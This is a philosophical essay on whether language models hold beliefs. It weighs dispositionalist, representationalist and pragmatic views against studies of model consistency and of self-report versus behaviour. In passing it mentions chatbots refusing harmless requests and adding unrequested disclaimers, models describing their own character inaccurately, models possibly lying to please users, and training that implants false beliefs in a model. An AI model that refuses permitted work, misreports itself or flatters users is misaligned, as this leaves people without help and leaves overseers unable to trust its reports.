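Yamin and colleagues tested whether models make correct inferences with probabilities. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, that 30 per cent of the smokers have heart disease and that 10 per cent of the others do. It should then estimate that 20 per cent of the whole group have heart disease (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2). The models' estimates were often inconsistent in this way, and by considerably more than those of a simple statistical program that the researchers used for comparison. No model was consistently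 better than the others. People are bad at this too, and Schwitzgebel requires only straightforward inferences, so this failure counts less against the models than failing to work out where the French foreign ministry is.

### What a model says and what it decides

Ordinary believers act on what they say. If a model puts the probability of disease at 80 per cent and then sends the patient home, either the estimate or the decision is a poor guide to what it believes.

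Yamin and colleagues looked for such mismatches in four kinds of diagnosis: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young children. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that the model couldn't make the two agree. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They used 200 cases of each kind and repeated each case five times.

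In one test, the researchers checked whether a model's stated probability included everything relevant that it used in deciding. If, among patients given a probability of 0.3, those the model diagnosed as ill were ill more often than those it cleared, its decisions contained information that its stated probabilities left out. The researchers found signs of this for every model on every kind of diagnosis. Predicting who was ill from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

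Their other test was whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and diagnosis, and in 6 the results were compatible with this but less clear. Only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever clearly went the wrong way. The mismatch between stated probabilities and decisions is a milder version of the one in Juliet's case, where her arguments for equality don't fully predict the marks she gives. It was small for the stronger models.

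Smolin and Wilder looked at agreement across a wider range of prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the werewolf game, and predicting which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they gave nine models 16 prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief in that case, and that a higher number always made a "yes" more likely. They estimated this number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

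The predictions were scored by how often they put pairs of cases in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, using a single stated probability to predict the other answers gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that came from using all those other answers together. Such a model's answer about a patient's kidneys therefore gives us most of what we need to predict its decision.

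Wilder points out that predictability isn't enough for belief, because plenty of things without beliefs are predictable. A sundial is one example. Smolin and Wilder's result is more specific than predictability, since the model's answers fit together as we would expect if it took the patient to be more or less likely to be ill. We recognise the same belief in a doctor this way.

The decisions in both studies were single answers to set questions. Chatbots now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks by writing and running programs or using other software. Single questions could not reveal some failures in this work, such as an agent saying that a file is in one folder but repeatedly looking for it in another. In the smart oven task, which is closer to agent work, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tools and realistic requirements, and its work followed the false temperature. Goldstein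 and Levinstein find suggestive signs of planning when models play games, but they think it is still an open question whether models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work.

### Common facts, obscure facts and matters of taste

How well a model matches depends a lot on the proposition. For common facts under ordinary questioning, capable models now come close to meeting all five conditions, and the main evidence against a match comes from conversations designed to make the models fail. We can't generalize in the same way about obscure facts, because one model may answer consistently while another guesses. On matters of taste, a model may have no belief* at all. Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* when the match is good enough for the purpose at hand. By that standard, someone planning a holiday in France could have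 credited even GPT-4 with believing* that Paris is the capital, but a chemistry teacher in March 2025 should not have relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the elements near manganese.

In the table, "measured" marks a result from a designed study, "trial" marks one of Schwitzgebel's informal tests, and "illustrative" marks an invented example of meeting or failing the condition.

| Condition | Common fact: the capital of France or Spain | Obscure fact: cobalt is two places right of manganese | Matter of taste: waffles are better than eggs |
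|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | Measured: models are reasonably consistent on simple factual topics when the wording changes | Trial: Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sometimes right and sometimes wrong | Trial: ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles and sometimes eggs |
| Use where relevant | Trial: GPT-4 used the fact to suggest trips that avoided Paris | Illustrative: a model puts cobalt in the right place when it writes out the whole row | Illustrative: a model plans a brunch around eggs just after preferring waffles |
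| Few denials | Measured: under pressure, some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain | Trial: Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron before it answered cobalt | Trial: ChatGPT 4.5 reversed its own preference |
| Inference | Illustrative: a model works out that the French foreign ministry is probably in Paris | Trial: Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out the number 27 but gave it to iron | Illustrative: a model that prefers waffles still ranks eggs as the best breakfast |
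| Stability | Trial: GPT-4 kept to Paris when Schwitzgebel suggested Nice | Illustrative: a model switches to nickel because a user sounds sure of it | Illustrative: a model changes its preference whenever the user states one |

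## Whether the standard should differ for language models

Suppose you tell a chatbot that there is beer in your fridge. It will say so if you ask later in the conversation, and it will conclude that there is beer in the house. But it can't walk to the fridge or hand a guest a bottle, and it may feel nothing if you report that the beer is gone. We could say the chatbot is a poor match for the stereotype of this belief, or we could leave fetching drinks and feeling surprised out of the standard for chatbots.

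The invented weights we used for Joe and Nina show how much depends on this choice. The chatbot gets 5 of a possible 12 points, 3 for saying that there is beer and 2 for the inference. It lacks two dispositions that need a body, going to the fridge (3) and offering beer to a guest (1). If we assume that it also has no conscious experience, it lacks the silent speech (1) and the surprise (2) too.

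| What we do about the missing dispositions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all against the chatbot | 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42 |
| Leave out the two that need a body | 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63 |
| Leave out the two that need experience | 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56 |
| Leave out all four | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

With the cut-off of 0.65 that we used for Polly, the chatbot counts as believing that there is beer in the fridge only if we leave out all four, although the chatbot is the same in every row. Its score is then perfect, but it is based on only two dispositions. A weather watcher that could think about the beer also scored 5 ÷ 5, but the only disposition on the list that it shares with the chatbot is the inference.

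The four main proposals for models are to keep the whole human stereotype, to leave out experience and ask only for belief*, to ask for more evidence than we would from a person, and to write a separate stereotype. To compare them, we can use Schwitzgebel's point that talk of belief is useful because people with some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have many of the others. If Joe says he has beer, we can predict where he will go when he wants one. If most people were like Geraldine, we could not make such predictions, and the stereotypes would have little purpose. So a stereotype is worth applying to models only if its dispositions tend to go together in models too.

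### Conscious experience

Schwitzgebel would keep the whole stereotype. On his view, an entity with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer, because it would match one important part of the stereotype but deviate sharply from the part about conscious experience. He argues that we ascribe beliefs partly to keep track of people's inner lives, including opinions they would never mention. He imagines someone who behaves just as if she found plaid dungarees hideous but feels delight whenever she sees them. Most of us would be reluctant to say she believes they are hideous.

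This example shows that the wrong experiences can count against a belief. Whether having no experiences also counts against it is less clear, since a chatbot without experience has no secret delight to conflict with its words. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but experience nothing.

His treatment of the weather watchers is more problematic. If incapacity excuses their lack of behaviour, why doesn't it also excuse a system without experience for never feeling surprised? Neither incapacity is a temporary obstacle like a gunman. He could say that experience matters more to us than behaviour, but he writes that we often care quite a bit more about behaviour. It would be more consistent to treat both the weather watchers and the system as in-between believers, or to say that we disregard part of the stereotype in both cases.

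Keeping the whole stereotype at least avoids a double standard, because a human with no conscious experience would be judged the same way. It also doesn't count against ordinary people who rarely talk to themselves silently, since they have plenty of other experiences that fit their beliefs.

The case for requiring only belief* draws on a thought experiment Schwitzgebel devised for another purpose. Trina and Jordan would do, think and feel the same things about plaid dungarees, but Jordan's mind has a very different internal structure. A philosopher who thinks belief requires a structure like Trina's will say that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel replies that we would then want a third word, "lululieve", for what they have in common. We would use it for new acquaintances, whose internal structure we didn't know, and it would be more useful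 for most ordinary purposes. He concludes that "lululieve" captures what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe".

Now suppose that Jordan is a chatbot with no conscious experience. We would still want a word, such as "believe*", for what Trina and Jordan have in common, for example when we ask each of them to choose a birthday present. But we would also want a word for what only Trina has, because we care whether a present will secretly disgust her. In the original story, Jordan lacked nothing we cared about. The revised story therefore supports having both words, but doesn't show that the wider one is what we meant by "believe".

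Belief* can also mislead us about people. A more extreme version of the silent Muscovite would praise Stalin's purges even to his family, and even after the regime fell, while silently condemning them every time. He would come close to believing* that the purges were right, although he believes they were wrong. Such people must be very rare, because nearly everyone who hides a belief would reveal it in some circumstances. Belief* could mislead us about a language model in the same way, but only if the model has experience, because without experience it can't have silent thoughts of this kind.

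This proposal doesn't favour models over people either, because people have beliefs* too. For example, Joe both believes and believes* that there is beer in his fridge.

### Bodies, tools and senses

Paralysis excuses Joe from going to the fridge, and we can check the excuse by asking what he would do if he recovered. We can often run a similar check on a model, because engineers can connect it to software tools or a robot. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Google's PaLM-E, which joined a language model to a robotic arm and could pick out and lift a bag of crisps on request. If a model that can say where the crisps are also reaches for the right place as soon as it has an arm, then lacking an arm excused its earlier failure to reach. If engineers have to train it separately to act on each fact it can state, that failure counts as a mismatch with the stereotype.

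In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a nine-by-nine grid. The model read a map and chose one move at a time, and it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. In three failures the researchers describe, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. We can't excuse this by its lack of a body, because it had every means of acting that the task required. It resembles Ben, who has read that the bridge is closed and drives to it anyway.

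Okcu and colleagues also estimated the size of the mismatch over 3,194 moves. They used the network's internal activity to infer the position it represented the model as occupying, and the model's choices to infer how much it valued each square. The mismatch is the value of the best move available from that position minus the value of the move the model made. On their scale, it averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first. However, the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. They predicted 45 per cent after reasoning. The mismatch may therefore be smaller after reasoning partly because the estimates of what the model valued were better.

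Shanahan gives bodies and senses a larger role. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022), Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, gives her the same answer. Shanahan allows Alice to say casually that Bob and BOT both knew, but denies that BOT has beliefs, properly speaking. Bob could look at a map, ask somebody or argue the matter out, but BOT can't check anything. For Shanahan, to have beliefs about the world we share, a believer must be able to revise them appropriately in response to evidence from that world.

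In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) describes a series of steps in which the word "belief" applies with fewer caveats as systems gain ways of finding things out. The series starts with the bare network, followed by a chatbot, a system that can also take in images, one that can fetch web pages or run programs, and finally a robot or a character in a virtual world. On this view, the word applies most naturally to people and other animals, who find something out and then change what they do and say. If someone asks whether the pot over there is full of water, we can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan offers this as advice about using the word and avoids claims about what belief really is.

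A person on the telephone can't look into the pot either, but she has looked into other pots and could look into this one if she were in the room, whereas BOT has never been able to check anything. Many chatbots can now examine a photograph of the pot, search the web and run programs, which makes them much more like her than BOT is.

The 2022 paper was more cautious about robots. It discussed SayCan, in which a language model helped a robot choose household actions such as finding a sponge. It recommended describing SayCan as carefully as a chatbot, because SayCan's language model had learned from text alone, whereas a child learns to speak by doing things with other people in a shared world. This difference is one of history, and Schwitzgebel holds that history doesn't matter if the right dispositions are present, except for any history that the dispositions themselves require. A dispositionalist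 can still treat SayCan's unusual training as a reason to test whether it has those dispositions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that text alone gives a model enough scope for action. They imagine a person who acts only by producing text, and see no reason to deny that this person has beliefs and desires. This is surely right, but the example limits only the person's actions, and we naturally picture someone who can see the screen and feel the chair. They reply to the worry about senses that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model, so a causal chain connects the model to cats. They add that a sufficiently capable system could form hypotheses about the causes of the text, as scientists do about things too small to see.

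Goldstein and Levinstein find the strongest evidence of action in coding agents, which divide a task into steps, write and test programs, and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in one file and then, after a test, believes it is in another. But they also give two reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goals, and the agents they discuss begin each session with no memory of the last. Neither reason seems decisive, because a programmer who fixes whatever her manager tells her to fix still has beliefs about the program, and someone with severe amnesia can look out of the window and believe that it is raining.

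They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in a question can change what a model does. They reply first that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, and second that a model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, so that its shifting answers are lies rather than signs that it has no beliefs. A dispositionalist would want more evidence before accepting the second reply. When stingy Joe denies having beer, he still goes to the fridge once his guest has left, which shows what he believes. If everything a model did changed along with its answers, there would be no other pattern to call its real belief.

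### Dogs, babies and Napoleon

Most people credit dogs and babies with beliefs, even though a dog can't tell anyone where it buried a bone, and a baby who pulls away a blanket to get at a toy can't say that the toy was there. Shanahan notes, however, that Donald Davidson questioned whether belief is possible without language. But if dogs and babies can have beliefs without language, it may seem unfair to require a chatbot to have a body.

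The comparison shows that a believer can lack a large part of the human stereotype, but not that any other part is enough. The dog goes back to the tree, digs in the right place, drives other dogs away, searches nearby if the bone is gone, and presumably feels something when it finds the hole empty. These dispositions go together, and we can use some of them to predict the rest. The chatbot that heard about the beer has only words and inferences, and the question is whether these predict anything else. We credit the dog with beliefs even though it will never talk, so the fact that the baby will eventually talk isn't why we credit her with them.

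Schwitzgebel observes that a partial match puzzles us less when it follows a familiar pattern. For example, a driver may know how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but be unable to put it into words. A chatbot can put an answer into words but lacks the practical ability, and the nearest familiar case is a quiz contestant who has memorised a sentence about St Helena. This may be why many people distrust a chatbot's fluent answers. But the comparison is unfair if the chatbot also concludes that Napoleon did not die in France, which the contestant can't do.

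A model can match the stereotype for a fact this remote nearly as well as a person can. Suppose we give 3 points for naming St Helena, 3 for concluding that Napoleon did not die in France, 2 for spotting the mistake in the guidebook to Elba, 1 for feeling puzzled by the film about Waterloo and 1 for travelling to the right island to see where he died. A chatbot with no body and no experience can have the first three dispositions and score 8 out of 10, or 0.8, even if we excuse none of the missing ones, compared with 0.42 for the beer. Its lack of senses also matters less here, because people learned where Napoleon died from books and teachers, whereas they usually find out about beer by looking in the fridge.

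If no disposition is necessary for a belief, and experience contributes so little to the stereotype for believing that Napoleon died on St Helena, a chatbot without experience might fully believe it. This is awkward for Schwitzgebel, who holds that the chatbot is at most an in-between believer. To keep that verdict, he would have to give experience more weight even for beliefs about remote facts, or say that a believer needs some experiences, though no particular one. The second option seems more natural, but his definition doesn't include that requirement.

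### Whether the dispositions go together in models

The best evidence that a language model's answers and decisions are related in a predictable way concerns questions of fact. Smolin and Wilder used one number for each case to predict a model's answers about kidney disease, werewolves and social science experiments. In a harder test, they worked out from two of these subjects how a model's stated probabilities, bets and other decisions were related, and then predicted its decisions in the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. Allowing two numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. So if we know how a strong model's answers are related on some subjects, we can tell how they will be related on another.

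How well the dispositions go together also depends on how the model acquired a claim. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents describing a false law of gravity, it changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on rewordings of a single description, instead of varied documents, had less effect on the model's other answers. Similarly, Polly learned about the Pilgrims from one sentence and could do little with it except repeat it.

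The results are much worse when models describe themselves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and Contreras found five consistent traits in the answers. In addition, 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to everyday requests. The average correlation between how a model described itself and how people rated it was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

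The raters could tell the models apart, since their ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models. Their ratings were most reliable for how guarded a model was, but on this trait they correlated at −0.14 with the models' own descriptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The models' descriptions matched the ratings best on how much unrequested material they add, with a correlation of 0.40, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models.

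Two other studies found similar results. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on four traits and found that how strongly they agreed with statements about a trait was a poor predictor of what they did in scenarios based on those statements. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), small and medium-sized models' descriptions of their own traits matched their behaviour about as often as expected by chance, and larger models' descriptions matched only occasionally.

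These studies leave open whether a model believes* its own self-description. A man who calls himself patient but shouts at waiters may sincerely believe he is patient and be wrong. Similarly, a model that describes itself as cautious but answers recklessly might have a false belief* about itself. We would then expect the belief* to show in other ways, such as surprise or correction when someone pointed out a reckless answer, but the studies did not look for this. They do show that we can't use a model's account of its own character to predict its conduct.

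The reason for having stereotypes supports ascribing beliefs* about factual questions to strong models, but gives much less support to taking models' descriptions of themselves at face value. It can't settle whether experience belongs in a model's stereotype. When a person says she is surprised to find no beer, we expect her to feel surprise, but there is no agreed way to find out whether a model that says the same thing feels anything. Ascribing belief* therefore has a practical advantage over ascribing full belief, because we can check everything it leads us to expect.

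### More evidence for the same standard

Some people would ask for more behavioural evidence from a model than from a person. A model's training text is full of sentences that people wrote because they believed them, so the model may produce such sentences without having the other dispositions in the stereotype. This is a good reason for caution, but it needn't change the standard. A doctor with an unreliable thermometer takes the temperature several times but doesn't change what counts as a fever.

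We can again use invented figures to compare how much evidence one right answer provides in people and in models. Suppose a person or a model is as likely as not to have the other dispositions for an obscure belief about chemistry. Among people, 95 per cent of those who have them give the right answer, and so do 5 per cent of those who lack them. The probability that a person who answers correctly has the other dispositions is then 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95. Among models, 95 per cent of those that have them also give the right answer, but so do 60 per cent of those that lack them, because the sentence was in their training text. The probability for a model is then only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.61.

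Now we ask the model to use the fact in a calculation. If 90 per cent of models with the rest of the dispositions can do this and 10 per cent of models without them can, and the two tests are independent, passing both raises the probability to 0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 0.06), or about 0.93. The model has to pass two tests to reach about the same probability that the person reached with one, but we are looking for the same dispositions in the model as in the person.

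The figure of 60 per cent must be based on evidence about models, not just on the fact that they learn by predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people also learn by picking up statistical patterns, and that a model might represent the world because doing so helps it predict what people write about the world. The figure will differ from model to model. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models need less extra testing than a weak model does when the subject is patients' kidneys, and Contreras's results suggest that any model needs a lot of extra testing on its descriptions of its own character.

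Asking for more evidence becomes a double standard if we keep asking after a model has passed the tests that would satisfy us about a person, or if we treat every lapse as proof that it believes nothing. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica 2026), someone in the audience interrupts a talk on medical decisions by language models to object to the word "beliefs". The speaker answers that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent, since what people report depends on how researchers ask. Smolin and Wilder likewise note that people contradict themselves when a question is framed differently, act against what they say, and break the rules of probability.

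We can use these comparisons to describe a model's failures, though not to excuse them. Schwitzgebel calls Ben an in-between believer, and if gpt-oss-20b often walks into walls that it has correctly reported, we should call it an in-between believer too. It would be unfair to conclude that it has no beliefs* about where the walls are.

High stakes could justify raising the standard itself, but for people as well as models. If a hospital is going to rely on a model's answer, it might require a score of 0.8 from the model, even though 0.65 is otherwise enough for a person. It would then have the same reason to require 0.8 from a junior doctor.

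### A stereotype written for models

We already use a different list of dispositions for dogs' beliefs, so we could write one for language models too. A person who reads that Olga is the mayor can say both who Olga is and who the mayor is. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", so a list for models could treat the two answers as separate dispositions. It could also include dispositions we rarely think to test in people, such as giving the same answer in a fresh conversation or in another language.

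In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose conditions specifically for models, but these are conditions for counting a representation inside the network as belief-like. This is a deep account in Schwitzgebel's sense, and he would want to know how such representations affect what the model does.

It isn't obvious who would supply a new behavioural list, because nobody has the lifelong practice with language models that people have in applying folk psychology to each other. Engineers who work with the models every day might be the right group to ask, but they would have to revise the list as new models appeared. They could also make it too easy to satisfy by including whatever models happen to do. Contreras's five traits illustrate this danger. The questionnaire answers for each trait went together very reliably, so a stereotype made up of those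 answers would fit the models well, but we could infer almost nothing from that fit about how the models treat their users.

The story of Trina and Jordan also counts against a completely separate stereotype for models. If that stereotype overlapped heavily with ours, we would soon want one word for what models and people have in common, as we did for believing and schmelieving. If there were little overlap, the word "belief" would mislead people. Someone who hears that a coding agent believes the file is in a certain folder will expect the agent to open that folder, and if the stereotype for models left this out, we would do better to use another word.

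## Whether it is a matter of practical choice

Even if we knew exactly how a chatbot responds to questions about the capital of France, and that it had no conscious experience, we could still ask whether it believes that Paris is the capital or only believes* it. For such questions, Schwitzgebel advises first checking whether the facts and our existing use of words settle the answer. If they don't, we may choose the answer that best serves our purposes and values.

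In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) calls a case antecedently open when the usual criteria for a term don't settle whether it applies. His example is the question of what counts as a person. You are a person and a coffee mug isn't, and no reasonable definition would change that. But a fetus, a human being without much of a cortex, a conscious robot and an enhanced chimpanzee would each meet some of the usual criteria and fail others. We can count them as persons, refuse to, or leave them in between. Whichever we do, we express a view about who deserves the most moral consideration, and we make it a little easier for others to hold it too.

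Schwitzgebel uses the term "pragmatic metaphysics" for making such classifications openly on practical grounds. He agrees that this is partly arguing about words. But he points to philosophers who treat disputes about "race" and "torture" as disputes about how to use those words, and who don't think them trivial. The definition of "torture," for example, can affect what an interrogator is allowed to do to a prisoner.

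### Daniel's opinions and Daniel's habits

Daniel, one of Schwitzgebel's invented characters, is a graduate student in philosophy who says passionately that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as high earners. He votes for the left, tips generously and argues with a conservative uncle about farm labourers and hotel staff. He feels no doubt about any of it. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and has to make an effort to be pleasant to a man who clears tables. When he tells such a man that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them. If he saw a labourer sprawling in an exit row on a plane and an engineer jammed into a middle seat, he might feel for a moment that something was wrong. Daniel knows this about himself, or at least suspects it.

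Intellectualists say that Daniel believes the working poor deserve equal respect, because they think sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. Saul Kripke, for example, proposed that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes what it states. Gendler would attribute Daniel's discordant behaviour to alief. Schwitzgebel thinks that a full believer must also live accordingly, so he counts Daniel, like Juliet, as an in-between believer.

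Schwitzgebel had earlier defended this verdict on psychological grounds. Here he treats the case as not already settled, so he needs a practical reason for his classification. His reason is that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy and should name the most important thing it plausibly can. He thinks how people generally act and react matters more than what they endorse on reflection, which we can call "judgment" instead.

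Schwitzgebel thinks the choice of word could also affect Daniel. If philosophers say that Daniel believes in equal respect, they imply that he has the attitude they care about most and that how he treats people is secondary. Daniel could then also find out what he believes just by noticing what he is inclined to say. On Schwitzgebel's view, he would have to think about whom he steps aside for in the hallway, which is less comfortable. In an earlier blog post, *Some Pragmatic Considerations Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2016), Schwitzgebel compares Daniel with Suleyma, who shares his opinions and lives by them. Intellectualists count both as believers, so they need another word for the difference.

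These are good reasons to care about how Daniel behaves, but weaker reasons to make the word "belief" depend on it. Gendler could say that Daniel believes in equal respect and still urge him to work on his aliefs. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle. He only guesses that philosophers will pay more attention to behaviour if it is part of what they mean by "belief". He also admits that Daniel might become defensive if we told him he didn't fully believe what he said, and that research hasn't settled whether confrontation or encouragement works better.

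His proposal also has a drawback, because we use belief reports both to pass on what people would say and to predict what they will do. Someone who believes that class starts at two will normally say so and also turn up at two, so one report serves both purposes. A single report about Daniel can't. If a friend asks whether he believes in equal respect and he answers "sort of", she will probably get the wrong idea about his opinions. But two custodians would have a point if they said behind his back that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect.

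### An argument about language models

We can extend this reasoning to language models, although Schwitzgebel doesn't set out the argument in this form:

1. Some cases of belief are antecedently open.
2. Language models are antecedently open cases.
3. We may settle an antecedently open case by considering our purposes and values.
4. So whether language models believe things is partly up to us.

Daniel's case seems to be open, so it is hard to deny that some cases of belief are. Even an epistemicist, who thinks there is an answer about Daniel that we can't discover, would have to decide how to talk about him, and would also have to worry about deciding wrongly.

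Language models vary too much for a single verdict. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept changing its answer about cobalt, no reasonable purpose could have made it a believer, just as none could make a coffee mug a person. At the other extreme, capable models respond so steadily to ordinary questions about Paris that we can safely say they believe* it is the capital of France, though it may be open whether they believe it in the full sense.

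Representationalists deny that this is a matter of practical choice, because they think researchers can find out whether a model has beliefs by studying the network, much as doctors found out which patients had polio. Schwitzgebel can grant that there is something to find in the network, but he doubts that the word "belief" already requires it. He thinks our everyday idea of belief contains conflicting elements, since people often talk as if beliefs were stored in the head and caused what we do, but also readily ascribe beliefs to imaginary creatures with very different internal structures. Philosophers can make the idea precise in either way, and he would choose on practical grounds.

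A representationalist could answer that everyday usage didn't settle whether whales were fish either, and that biologists were right to look inside them. This is fair, but it depends on psychologists finding an inner state as distinctive as a whale's lungs. If they find several states that each play part of the role of belief, we will have to choose which to call beliefs.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that the case is open. It surveys theories of belief and desire, from dispositionalism to representationalism, and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks, can have both. If every plausible theory gave the same answer, we would have no choice to make. But *AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience, from "wide" dispositionalism, which includes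 it. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide, so whether a language agent has beliefs on his account also depends on whether it has conscious experiences.

Whether a chatbot has experiences doesn't seem to be up to us, even if nobody knows the answer. If we lose the key to a box, we still can't choose whether there is a cat inside. Similarly, a chatbot either feels surprise or doesn't, whatever our purposes. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree about consciousness in AI for a long time, because any test will rest on assumptions that some of them reject. Even so, we can choose only whether the word "belief" should require experience.

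### Putnam's robot

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, took a more radical view. He imagined a robot called Oscar with the same psychological organisation as a human being. He rejected arguments that Oscar must be conscious, that Oscar can't be, and that we can never know. He concluded that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". On his view, we have to decide whether to treat such robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the sentence "Oscar is conscious" has no truth value.

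To support this, Putnam imagined robots that build other robots. A robot philosopher knows exactly how the new robots work but wonders whether they really have sensations. Putnam thought we would find it obvious that the philosopher has nothing further to discover, and he argued that we are in the same position with Oscar.

However, this is obvious only if we assume that the philosopher's sensations are just a kind of organisation. If the philosopher really feels pain, we can sensibly ask whether the new machines feel it too. Putnam's preference for counting robots as conscious also fits his conclusion badly. His reason was that discriminating against robots for having hard bodies is as silly as discriminating against people for the colour of their skin. But racial discrimination wrongs people who can suffer regardless of what anyone decides about them. If there is no fact about whether Oscar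 can suffer until we decide, it is hard to see how deciding against him would wrong anyone.

Even if Putnam is right about Oscar, his argument doesn't apply directly to chatbots, which don't have the psychological organisation of a human being. A commentator at the same symposium already thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote".

### Conflicting purposes

If we leave consciousness aside and ask only how to use the word "belief", our purposes may still differ. A company building a tutoring program wants a short way to say that a chatbot reliably gets a fact right and uses it properly, and "believes" or "knows" works well for that. A mother whose lonely son talks to a companion chatbot all evening might prefer that nobody tell him the chatbot believes in him.

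Conflicts like this limit what we can conclude from purposes, though they don't show that purposes are irrelevant. Schwitzgebel allows that some philosophers may have good practical reasons to be intellectualists even if most don't. Likewise, the tutoring company's engineers could use "believes" among themselves while the companion chatbot's makers avoided it. But people share a language, and the lonely son will have heard the word from other people even if the chatbot's makers never use it.

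The people who choose may also have a stake in the answer. Daniel would presumably prefer intellectualism because it lets him keep his good opinion of himself. A company might like to say that its chatbot knows medicine when it is selling subscriptions, but that the chatbot has no beliefs when somebody sues. Schwitzgebel's method doesn't automatically rule this out, since selling subscriptions is also a purpose. But his argument appeals to what we ought to care about, so the company would have to show that its choice served more than its profits.

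Schwitzgebel's reasons for rejecting intellectualism about people also may not apply to every chatbot. In a comment on his 2016 post, François Kammerer pointed out that intellectualism leaves little out if someone's most important actions are nearly all careful statements, and Schwitzgebel agreed. A chatbot that only answers questions nearly fits that description, but an agent that also edits files or pays refunds can say one thing and do another, as Daniel does.

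### Dropping the asterisk

Schwitzgebel also imagines a robot that helps nurses and predicts how we will talk about it. We will want to say it knows where a patient's pills are if it rolls straight to the right drawer, and that it doesn't know if it has to search the room. If someone moves the pills while it is away, we will explain why it goes to the drawer by saying it believes they are still there. Strictly, we should say it believes* this. But the asterisk is hard to pronounce, and he expects people to leave it out until the new use seems literal and any remaining doubt seems like "a philosopher's quibble".

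Schwitzgebel is probably right that people will drop the asterisk, but this doesn't show that they should. A nurse who hears that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer needs to know where it will go, and she can tell that without the asterisk. The asterisk matters more in his example of companion robots that remember* a friend's birthday, because without it the friend may conclude that somebody has been thinking of him. Schwitzgebel notes that if "belief" changes its meaning, we will need other words to keep track of whether a robot is conscious. Until people have those words, dropping the asterisk will make it harder to express the difference between a robot that is conscious and one that isn't.

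The change would also not show that robots had believed things all along in our present sense. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and people began to use the word for machines without discovering that the machines were computers in that older sense.

Turing (1950) had already made a similar forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicting that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". But he thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by taking a Gallup poll of how people use the words. He proposed asking instead whether a computer could imitate a person in conversation well enough to fool a questioner. People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, though some philosophers would probably still dispute it.

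Turing thought that we credit one another with thought by "polite convention", because none of us can feel anyone else thinking. This makes our treatment of other people look rather like a choice as well. But whether other people think doesn't depend on the convention, which only saves us from arguing about something we already have good reason to accept.

### Posłajko's higher bar

Schwitzgebel invited Posłajko to welcome the new usage, since both deny that belief has a hidden essence that could stop us from extending the word. Posłajko calls his position minimal non-realism. He thinks that beliefs exist and that we can truly ascribe them, but that the people who share a belief don't form a natural kind. He compares such people to heads of state. Many people really are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to single them out. But some have only ceremonial duties and others rule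 as near-dictators, so we can infer little else about them from the title. Predators, by contrast, apparently share a good deal besides hunting.

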